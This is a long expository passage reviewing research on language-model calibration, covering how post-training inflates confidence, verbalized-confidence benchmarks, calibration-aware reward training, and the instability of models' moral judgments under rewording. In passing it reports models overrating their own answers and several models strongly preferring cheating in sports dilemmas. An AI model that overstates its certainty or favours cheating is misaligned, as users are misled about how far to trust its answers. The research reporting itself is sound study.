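The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token such as "B", but in ordinary writing a model can give the same answer in different words, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A model that is calibrated on each token therefore isn't obviously calibrated on what its answers mean. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain when it should be. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

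Their argument is that a miscalibrated base model would be missing an easy way to lower its loss. Suppose that on the questions where a model has confidence $c$ in its top answer, that answer is right with frequency $a$. Now rescale the model's probabilities so that its confidence on these questions becomes $c'$, without changing how it divides probability among different wordings of the top answer, or among the alternatives. The average loss falls by

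$$a \log\frac{c'}{c} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-c'}{1-c}.$$

With $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, lowering the confidence to 0.6 reduces the loss by about 0.02. Adjusting the confidence can always reduce the loss unless $c$ already equals $a$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its top-answer confidence would lower its loss.

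The rest of the explanation assumes that training makes whatever easy improvements are available, which is plausible but not proved. The adjustment also has to be easy for the model to make. To write "Paris" less often when it is 70% confident, the model must in effect have an estimate of that 70% before it writes its first word. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration in base models that can anticipate their own answers, whether or not those answers are right.

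They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including very small ones, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. A model can therefore be well calibrated on facts while knowing rather little, so calibration alone is not a sign of good judgment in other areas.

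Base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. That fits the theory, since a model can't predict an answer it still has to work out. The models were underconfident, because the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others.

### What post-training changes

The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, when developers replace the text-prediction loss with other objectives. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained on example conversations with the ordinary text-prediction loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on comparisons between better and worse replies, was much less well calibrated.

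A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's best guess is B, with a 60% chance of being right, and its only alternative is C, with 40%. If training rewards right answers with 1 point and wrong ones with 0, a model that answers B with probability $p$ expects

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

points, which is highest at $p = 1$. Always answering B is a sensible policy for scoring points. But anyone who then reads the probability of B as the model's confidence will find 100% where 60% would be right. Rewards based on human ratings can add to the problem if raters like confident answers.

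*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how much post-training worsens calibration in six open models with published base and post-trained versions. The test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Confidence is the token probability of each option, and the expected calibration error (ECE) covers all four options rather than only the chosen one.

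| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase came from the training rather than the chat format, which marks the text as turns between a user and an assistant. Without that format, the assistants still had an average ECE of 0.19.

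Models are also more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each assistant a question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked for the confidence estimate. This is surprising because models are known to tend to agree with users. The effect was smaller, at 8 to 22 points, in GPT-5.2, a commercial model.

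It can be reasonable for a model to put some extra trust in its own answer, because it normally gives the answer it thinks best. But that doesn't justify the models' confidence in the multiple-choice test, where the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn one after another. Only one option could be right, yet the models' confidences in the four "own" answers added up to between about 200% and 315%, depending on the method. For the user's answers, the totals were lower but still above 100% (135% to 243%).

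An easy way to get a better confidence estimate is to paste the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident the model is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers, so their results don't show whether models also overrate their own answers to subjective questions.

### How calibrated assistants are now

Most users never see token probabilities, so recent tests rely on *verbalized confidence*, the confidence a model states in its answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

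Calibration differed greatly across the question sets behind that 9-point gap. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got only 59% right. On science trivia and school reading tests, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

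Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which they could change difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. The models' average confidence was 34% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was under 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

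The likely cause is that models' confidence varies with difficulty, but not enough. A model that gave 80% confidence on every question, and got 60% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones right, would be 20 points overconfident on the hard questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. On an even mixture it would look almost calibrated, with 80% confidence and 77.5% accuracy. A headline figure such as "9 points overconfident" therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

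Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the lifespan questions. Their stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their average ECE was 0.04 instead of 0.15. Michael and colleagues suggest that reflection helps models as it helps people, who become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. That explanation is a guess, since the reasoning models were also mostly the larger ones.

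*Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests more recent models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions were split equally among physical scenarios, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They ran the test three times on each of fifteen models. Guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

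| Tested | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

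Claude Opus improved quickly over three versions. Between 4.1 and 4.5, the Brier score fell mainly because the model became more accurate, while the ECE rose slightly. Between 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE halved. Newer models are not always better, though, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, had the worst score. Five of the fifteen models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and honestly reporting 25% confidence.

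The comparison with humans is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The unknowable questions are also a little suspect as a test. Models tended to report 25% confidence on them but guessed right considerably more often. This counts as underconfidence, but it may only mean that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

Claude Sonnet 5, a still newer model, also appeared well calibrated in a small test. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report an ECE of 0.05 on 99 trivia questions, but with only eight wrong answers, this is weak evidence. They also asked Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model for their confidence in the same answers again, rewording the request without changing its meaning. For 4% to 9% of the answers, the stated confidence moved from one side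 of 80% to the other. If wording matters this much for trivia, it is a serious worry for moral questions too.

Models are still at their worst on obscure facts. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. It answered 7% correctly, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.66. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer would be right. The probe was trained only on ordinary trivia, yet its ECE on the hard questions was 0.075. So a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated even when its internal activity contains the information for a much better estimate.

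### Training for calibration

If rewarding only right answers encourages overconfidence, one remedy is to reward good confidence reports as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. Its reward is

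$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 50% costs 0.25, and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81.

It may look as though the two parts of the reward could work against each other. To see that they don't, suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

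$$p - \left[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

Whatever the answer, the best confidence to report is $q = p$. The model's expected reward is then $p^2$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be false and reporting 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss of text prediction can also favor false answers. With natural logarithms, an honest 30% answer would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

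Damani and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
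| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

(The base model does badly here even though base models are usually calibrated, because this is the confidence it states in words, not how often it gives each answer.)

The improvement in calibration transfers only partly to unfamiliar tasks. Calibration error (ECE) on those tasks is less than half of what ordinary reward training produces, but still seven times as large as on the trained task. AUROC, in the last column, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it rose from 0.50 to 0.68. A model could lower its ECE by sounding less sure of everything, but that would leave its AUROC unchanged, so the increase shows that the model's confidence also became a better guide to which answers were right. Prompting to reason about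 uncertainty helped the model rewarded for right answers much less, with an ECE of 0.39 on the unfamiliar tasks.

Xi and colleagues found similar transfer by a different method. They replaced the confidence in Qwen3-14B's own answers to trivia questions with their probe's estimate, and trained the model's base version on the edited answers. On three other sets of factual questions, the average ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.11. They kept to factual questions partly because other work had found that calibration does not transfer between families of tasks. Their own probe was also poorly calibrated on a set of mathematics problems, though it still ranked answers usefully.

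How far calibration training generalizes seems to depend on the method and on how much the new task differs from the training tasks. All the tasks in these experiments had answer keys, and both methods need one. In Damani's reward, $z$ can't be set until someone decides whether the answer is correct. For a contested moral question, a developer would have to replace the answer key with something else, such as a majority verdict, and would then be training the model to match that.

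### What the same loss rewards on moral text

This paragraph's argument is inferred from how the training loss works, not from experiments. A base model minimizes its loss on moral text, as on any other text, by predicting what people write. If 70% of the passages that start in a certain way go on to condemn eating meat, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%. It is then well calibrated on a factual question, how such passages continue, but its loss doesn't depend on whether eating meat is wrong.

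The same is true of the capital of Australia, but people can look capitals up and correct one another's mistakes, which keeps what they write close to the truth. Where writing is less reliable, we should expect models to be less well calibrated, even on factual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover a test of common human misconceptions, because the right answers differ from what the training text would suggest. Meyer and colleagues found that when a model answered a trivia question wrongly, it sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts. In ethics, nobody can check how closely people's writing matches the truth. A model trained only on the writings of the slaveholding society described earlier could reach the lowest possible loss while sharing the majority's view.

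Text prediction doesn't guarantee that a model meets the agreement standard either, because the share of passages that take a position can be quite different from the share of people who hold it. Most people write very little, so the views of those who write a great deal are overrepresented. People also tend to write about what they disagree on, and hardly anyone bothers to argue that torturing someone for fun is wrong.

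Even so, a model's moral confidence need not be poor. Moral writing contains arguments as well as verdicts, and a model that predicts arguments well may learn something about which ones are good. People also learn much of their ethics from what others say. But the pretraining loss, which explains why a base model's 70% on a quiz question means a 70% chance of being right, doesn't give that meaning to a 70% on a question about euthanasia. Post-training can then change that number for reasons unrelated to truth or agreement.

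## How moral confidence is elicited and how stable it is

The same model can look certain about a moral question when researchers ask it one way and undecided when they ask it another way. In one experiment, relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed most of a model's apparent moral preferences.

The methods are easiest to compare on a single dilemma. A nurse sees a colleague give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient is unharmed, and the colleague begs her not to report the mistake. Should she report it?

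### Inferring confidence from choices

One method offers the model two options, (A) report it and (B) keep quiet, and reads off the token probabilities of "A" and "B". Suppose these are 30% and 10%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 75% and 25%, which looks like a moderate preference for reporting. The rescaling hides the other 60%, which the model gave to words such as "I" or "Both" that might have opened a refusal or a longer answer.

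Token probabilities are also misleading for models that reason before they answer. If a model chooses (A) in seven runs out of ten and (B) in the other three, the final letter may have a probability near 100% in every run, because the preceding reasoning has already determined the answer.

Repeated sampling, which Nakkiran and colleagues used on trivia and mathematics, avoids this problem. If a model answers (A) seven times out of ten, that counts as 70% confidence in (A). The count depends on the *temperature*, a setting that works like the $T$ in temperature scaling. At a temperature of 1, the answers follow the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures produce the most likely answer more often. With one-word answers, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{1/T}$ to 1. At a temperature of 0.4 that is 32 to 1, so an 80/20 preference looks like 97/3. The studies in this section used temperatures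 of 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so their measures of certainty aren't directly comparable.

Even at a temperature of 1, the count measures how often a model gives an answer, which may differ from how sure it is. Training that rewards only right answers encourages a model to give its best guess every time, and this habit could easily carry over from factual questions to moral ones like the nurse's.

### Asking for a number

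Verbalized confidence is simpler to collect and works with any chatbot, but it isn't always clear what the stated percentage refers to. An 80% could be the model's confidence that its answer is right, that most people would agree, or that it has given the best answer it can. These confidence levels are usually similar on a factual question with a known answer, but they can differ on a moral one.

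Stated percentages also change when they shouldn't. On factual questions, as described earlier, rewording the request or presenting an answer as the model's own changed them, and there is no obvious reason moral questions would be different.

On a sliding scale, the model rates an act from, for example, 0 (keeping quiet is perfectly acceptable) to 100 (keeping quiet is gravely wrong). This rating combines the certitude and importance that Smith distinguished, so a researcher should ask about them separately. Averages are also ambiguous, since five ratings of 10 and five of 90 have the same average as ten ratings of 50. Reporting the spread of the ratings distinguishes these cases.

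### Letting the model not choose

Adding "undecided" to the list of answers lets a model express doubt without picking a side at random. But entropy can then be a misleading measure of uncertainty, because a model that answers "undecided" every time has an entropy of 0 bits, the same as a model that is certain the nurse should report. Researchers therefore have to count "undecided" separately. They should also distinguish it from "neither is better", which can be a confident judgment, and from a refusal to answer.

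The last method lets models answer in their own words and looks for hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked models to explain their verdicts on everyday conflicts. They counted confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtracted tentative ones such as "seems" and "perhaps", and divided by the length of the text. Retelling a conflict in the third person raised the score most, by 0.082 per 100 words. That is about one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, in every 1,200 words. Each explanation was a paragraph long, so hardly any reader would notice the change.

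The same retelling made the models' explanations sound slightly surer but their verdicts much less stable. Word counts also don't show what a word applies to. "The colleague is clearly upset" counts as confidence, although "clearly" applies to the colleague's mood and not to whether the nurse should report her.

### MoralChoice

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models, from very small open ones to GPT-4. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Later researchers still use their scenarios and measures.

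The scenarios build on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In the 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of running them over. GPT-4 drafted these, and three human annotators voted on whether each was clear. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, there are reasons against both actions. In one, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die. Scherrer and colleagues wrote 100 of these by hand, had another OpenAI model produce more in the same style, and reviewed the results themselves. The label "ambiguous" therefore reflects how they built the scenarios rather than a measured split in human opinion.

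Models can express the same choice in many ways, such as "A", "I would refuse" or "Refuse to assist". The *action likelihood* adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scenario, $a$ is an action, and $c(a)$ is the set of all texts $s$ that express the choice of $a$. Listing all these texts is impossible, and token probabilities were not available for GPT-4 and Claude, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 1.

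Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, using three templates with the actions in both orders. For each form, they collected ten answers to ambiguous scenarios and five to clear ones. With only five answers, a model that gives an answer 90% of the time will look completely certain in 59% of cases, because it will give that answer all five times. The researchers excluded invalid answers, and if a model gave no valid answer to a template, they entered a likelihood of 0.5, so a complete refusal counted as maximum uncertainty.

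Averaging the action likelihood over the six forms gives the *marginal action likelihood*. This average needs care. Suppose one wording gives option 1 a probability of 0.95 and the reversed wording gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit and looks like complete uncertainty. Yet the entropy of each answer on its own is

$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

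so the model was nearly certain both times. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the average entropy within each wording, and a consistency score. The three measures fit together:

$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy} + (1 - \text{consistency})$$

| Model | Option 1, first wording | Option 1, reversed wording | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
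| Changes with the wording | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decided | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |

The entropy of the average is the same for the first two models, but the other two measures differ. The first model may simply have no preference between the options, even though its answers change with their order. If it multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 19, an option with even odds gets 95% when it comes first and 5% when it comes second. In that case, the full bit correctly describes the model's view of the dilemma, and the 0.29 bits only reflect its habit of favouring the first option.

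In the survey's clear scenarios, most models strongly preferred the commonsense action, but six of the smallest seemed uncertain. OpenAI's three small models were fairly certain of their answer to any one wording of a question, but the answer changed with the wording. The small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain whatever the wording. Larger models did not always choose the commonsense action either. In some scenarios about sports and games, at least 7 of the 28 models strongly preferred cheating, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

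Most models were uncertain on the ambiguous scenarios, but seven were not, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Their entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 80/20. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between their choices. All four, for example, strongly preferred refusing to help the dying mother. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had led these models to favor one option, and that this tendency carried over to dilemmas without a clear answer, but they did not test this.

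### Newer models are more decisive

The finding that most models are uncertain about ambiguous dilemmas is out of date. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer (2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*) put 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected 60 answers per scenario from each model, using the same three templates in both orders, with ten samples of each. Most models now had a clear preference in most scenarios, usually for the action that follows the moral rule. For 19 of the 22, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%, and for many of the newer ones it was below 25%.

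Sauter and Schirmer kept only scenarios in which annotators had agreed that exactly one action breaks the rule, and they made some of the descriptions more neutral. Their scenarios may therefore be easier than the full set. But this can't fully explain why newer models were more decisive, because older models such as Llama 2 were less decisive on the same scenarios. The large commercial models that took sides in 2023 now look more like early examples of a trend than exceptions. Sauter and Schirmer also think preference training is the likely cause, but they too compared finished models rather than varying the training.

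It is less clear that the newer models are committed to moral rules. In many of these scenarios, keeping the rule means refusing to act. In one, the model must choose whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. A model that prefers doing nothing would keep the rules in these scenarios and so look strongly committed to them.

### Labels and order

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) examined how much the format of a question affects a model's moral judgements. They started from a study in which Takemoto gave language models scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment on public opinion about self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups dies. The groups vary in number, age, gender, fitness, social status and species (some of the potential victims are pets).

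Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's results for Llama 2, a small model with 7 billion parameters. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

A model that always picks the same label can appear to have moral preferences if the scenarios are unbalanced, as happened with Llama 2. The option that favoured the larger group was Case 1 about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving more people. It would also have seemed to prefer pets to humans, because the option that favoured pets was usually Case 1 too.

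Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with a balanced order and tested four open models on 16 versions of each question. The versions differed in labels, order, punctuation and small details of the instructions. As a control, they used clear cases in which the car either kills a group or spares it, with nobody else at risk in either case.

| Model | Same answer to a dilemma in all 16 versions | Right answer to a clear case in all 16 versions |
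|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.01% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 12.6% | 64.5% |

Sixteen identical answers is a demanding standard, but even a single change altered the 70B model's answer to a dilemma 16% of the time on average if the labels stayed "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% of the time with "(A)" and "(B)". Both rates are large for changes that don't affect who lives or dies.

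Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason morally about these dilemmas, but some of their evidence has a more charitable explanation. For pairs of groups that differ in only one respect, they checked whether the original question and two altered versions all produced the same answer. When only gender differed, the 70B model's answers disagreed 70% of the time, close to the 75% expected if it chose at random. Consistent answers to these pairs would be more worrying, because a model that considers gender irrelevant to who should live has no moral reason to choose either group, and its choice will be arbitrary.

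### Yes, no and doing nothing

Either of two yes-or-no questions can also express the nurse's dilemma: "Should she report it?" or "Should she keep quiet?" Both describe the same choice, so a consistent model that says no to one should say yes to the other. A model with *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing when acting would be as good or better, says no to the first and yes to the second. A model that tends to say no will say it to both, and so recommend keeping quiet in reply to the first and reporting in reply to the second.

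Asking both questions separates a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose a model says no to the first question 80% of the time and to the second 60% of the time. It recommends reporting in 20% of its answers to the first and 60% of its answers to the second. The average is 40%, which is a mild preference for inaction. It says no in 70% of all its answers, which is a stronger preference for "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model is 80% confident the nurse should keep quiet.

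*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found both biases in language models. Its first experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 American participants on 22 problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The comparison with people matters because inaction is sometimes the better choice, so preferring it is not necessarily a bias.

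A second experiment used reworded versions of the dilemmas with the same underlying choices. Unlike people, the models tended to answer no, although the abstract of an earlier version by Cheung and colleagues names GPT-4o as an exception. According to Dolan, both biases also appeared in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the base model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments didn't. This is better evidence about post-training than a comparison of unrelated models, because the versions share a starting point. However, it covers only one model family and doesn't identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible.

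### Who tells the story

The nurse might ask about her own situation, or someone else might describe it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether this difference affects models' judgments, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in several ways. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict.

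Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions without changing the posts. In one test they asked for the explanation before the verdict, and in another they moved the instructions into the system message, the part of a prompt where developers usually put them. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, except in the first column, which gives the share of posts that did not get the same verdict from three identical requests.

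| Model | Identical requests | Trivial edits | Change of viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 is the most interesting case. It almost always repeated its verdict when asked again in the same way, so repeated sampling would rate it as highly confident. Yet moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. (The last two columns rest on only 100 posts, but the gap is far too large to be an accident.)

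Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, probably have a small effect on models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this effect as noise because it is about as large as the disagreement between identical requests. But the flip rate compares one new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones, and by chance alone, a new verdict would differ from that majority less often than three identical requests would fail to agree.

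Changing the viewpoint from first to third person clearly matters more, but the rewriting also removed the forum's vocabulary, and the models received instructions to match the new format. Some of the effect may therefore come from models no longer recognizing a familiar kind of post. It can also be reasonable to judge a first-person account differently, since people who describe their own conflicts tend to leave out what makes them look bad.

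Removing all instructions had the largest effect. When the models saw only the post and replied freely, 55% of the verdicts differed from the original ones. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% gave no verdict. The 55% is probably too high, because another model sorted the free replies into the five categories, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample. Sorting errors are less likely to explain the fall in blame. A chatbot that readily finds fault in a benchmark may mostly offer support and practical advice when someone describes their day without asking for a judgment.

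Even with more thinking, four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19% of their verdicts across the different instructions. The three models whose reasoning was visible gave matching verdicts 38% of the time in cases where they rechecked their conclusions under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76% where they never rechecked. Difficult conflicts probably cause both rechecking and disagreement. Researchers might therefore be able to use rechecking as a rough signal of uncertainty, even when the final verdict sounds firm.

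### Context that may deserve a different answer

A model shouldn't change its verdict because of a label, but it may have good reason to when it learns something relevant. Sauter and Schirmer tested this by changing details in the MoralChoice dilemmas. In versions of the hostage scenario, they mentioned that killing the gang's leader could prevent further crimes, described the hostages' terrified screams, or replaced the hostages with "your family".

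Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift didn't depend on how strongly a model had favoured the rule to begin with. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, for example, were rarely close to evenly split on the original dilemmas, yet they often reversed their choice when the context changed.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, support for breaking the rule also shifted, rising by 12 points when someone close to them was at risk, 11 when the suffering was described vividly and 8 when the benefits were stated explicitly. For most models, stating the benefits had the largest effect. The participants were mostly young Europeans, so these figures are a rough guide at best, and they don't show which shifts are justified. A utilitarian, for example, would say that good consequences should affect the judgment but that it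 shouldn't matter whether the hostages are your own family.

These shifts also affect measures of confidence. If extra context raises the probability of breaking the rule from 10% to 20%, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.72 bits. The model looks less certain, although it may only have given proper weight to a new consideration.

### Which readings hold up

We learn very little about a model's moral views from a confidence figure based on a single wording, however many times the researcher repeats the question. Averages over several templates and both answer orders are more trustworthy, especially when reported with a consistency score. Newer models remain decisive on MoralChoice when measured this way, and their decisiveness hardly changed when Sauter and Schirmer let them reason first. But each scenario kept the same two actions, so averaging over templates doesn't remove a preference for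 inaction.

Some individual preferences are also stable. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, the 70B model was fairly consistent about saving humans rather than pets (its answers disagreed 16% of the time) and more lives rather than fewer (22%). Nearly half of the disagreement came from one format that listed "Case 2" before "Case 1", which the model may rarely have seen in training.

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, rewriting a post changed only 9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault, but about half of verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault. Verdicts were also more likely to change on posts where a model gave varying answers to identical requests, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Repeated sampling therefore detects some real uncertainty but misses a good deal of it.

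### Would factual questions be steadier?

None of these studies includes factual questions for comparison, so they can't show whether moral confidence is unusually unstable. The closest comparison is Oh and Demberg's control, a set of clear moral cases. The 70B model got 64.5% of these right in all 16 versions, but gave the same answer in all 16 for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Since the clear cases are also moral questions, the difference may depend more on how close the choice is than on its subject.

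Suppose a model multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 19. If it would otherwise be evenly split between two options, its confidence in each is 95% when that option comes first and 5% when it comes second. If it would otherwise be 99% sure of an option, putting that option second lowers the odds from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the model is still 84% sure and its preferred answer doesn't change. The same bias can therefore reverse a close moral choice without changing an easy one, and it should affect close and easy questions about geography in the same way.

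Researchers have also found order effects on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so at least part of the instability comes from the question format rather than the moral content. To test whether moral content adds to it, researchers would have to match each dilemma with a factual question on which the model is about equally uncertain, then change the labels, order and wording of both in the same way.

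## Whether models know how much people disagree

Whether the nurse should report her colleague is a moral question, but a survey can settle the factual question of how many people think she should. Factual calibration might therefore affect a model's moral confidence. A well-informed model might know that people split 60/40 on the nurse's choice, and might be less sure of its own answer for that reason.

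The route requires two things of a model. It has to forecast how people's answers divide, and it has to let the forecast govern its own confidence. A model that states the 60/40 split correctly and then recommends reporting with 99% confidence can forecast, but its forecast has no effect on its advice. (Whether it should have one depends on the objections to the agreement standard described earlier.)

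### Forecasting the split

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting such forecasts. They had 727 American adults rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They also used 38 questions on family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys national samples in 32 countries.

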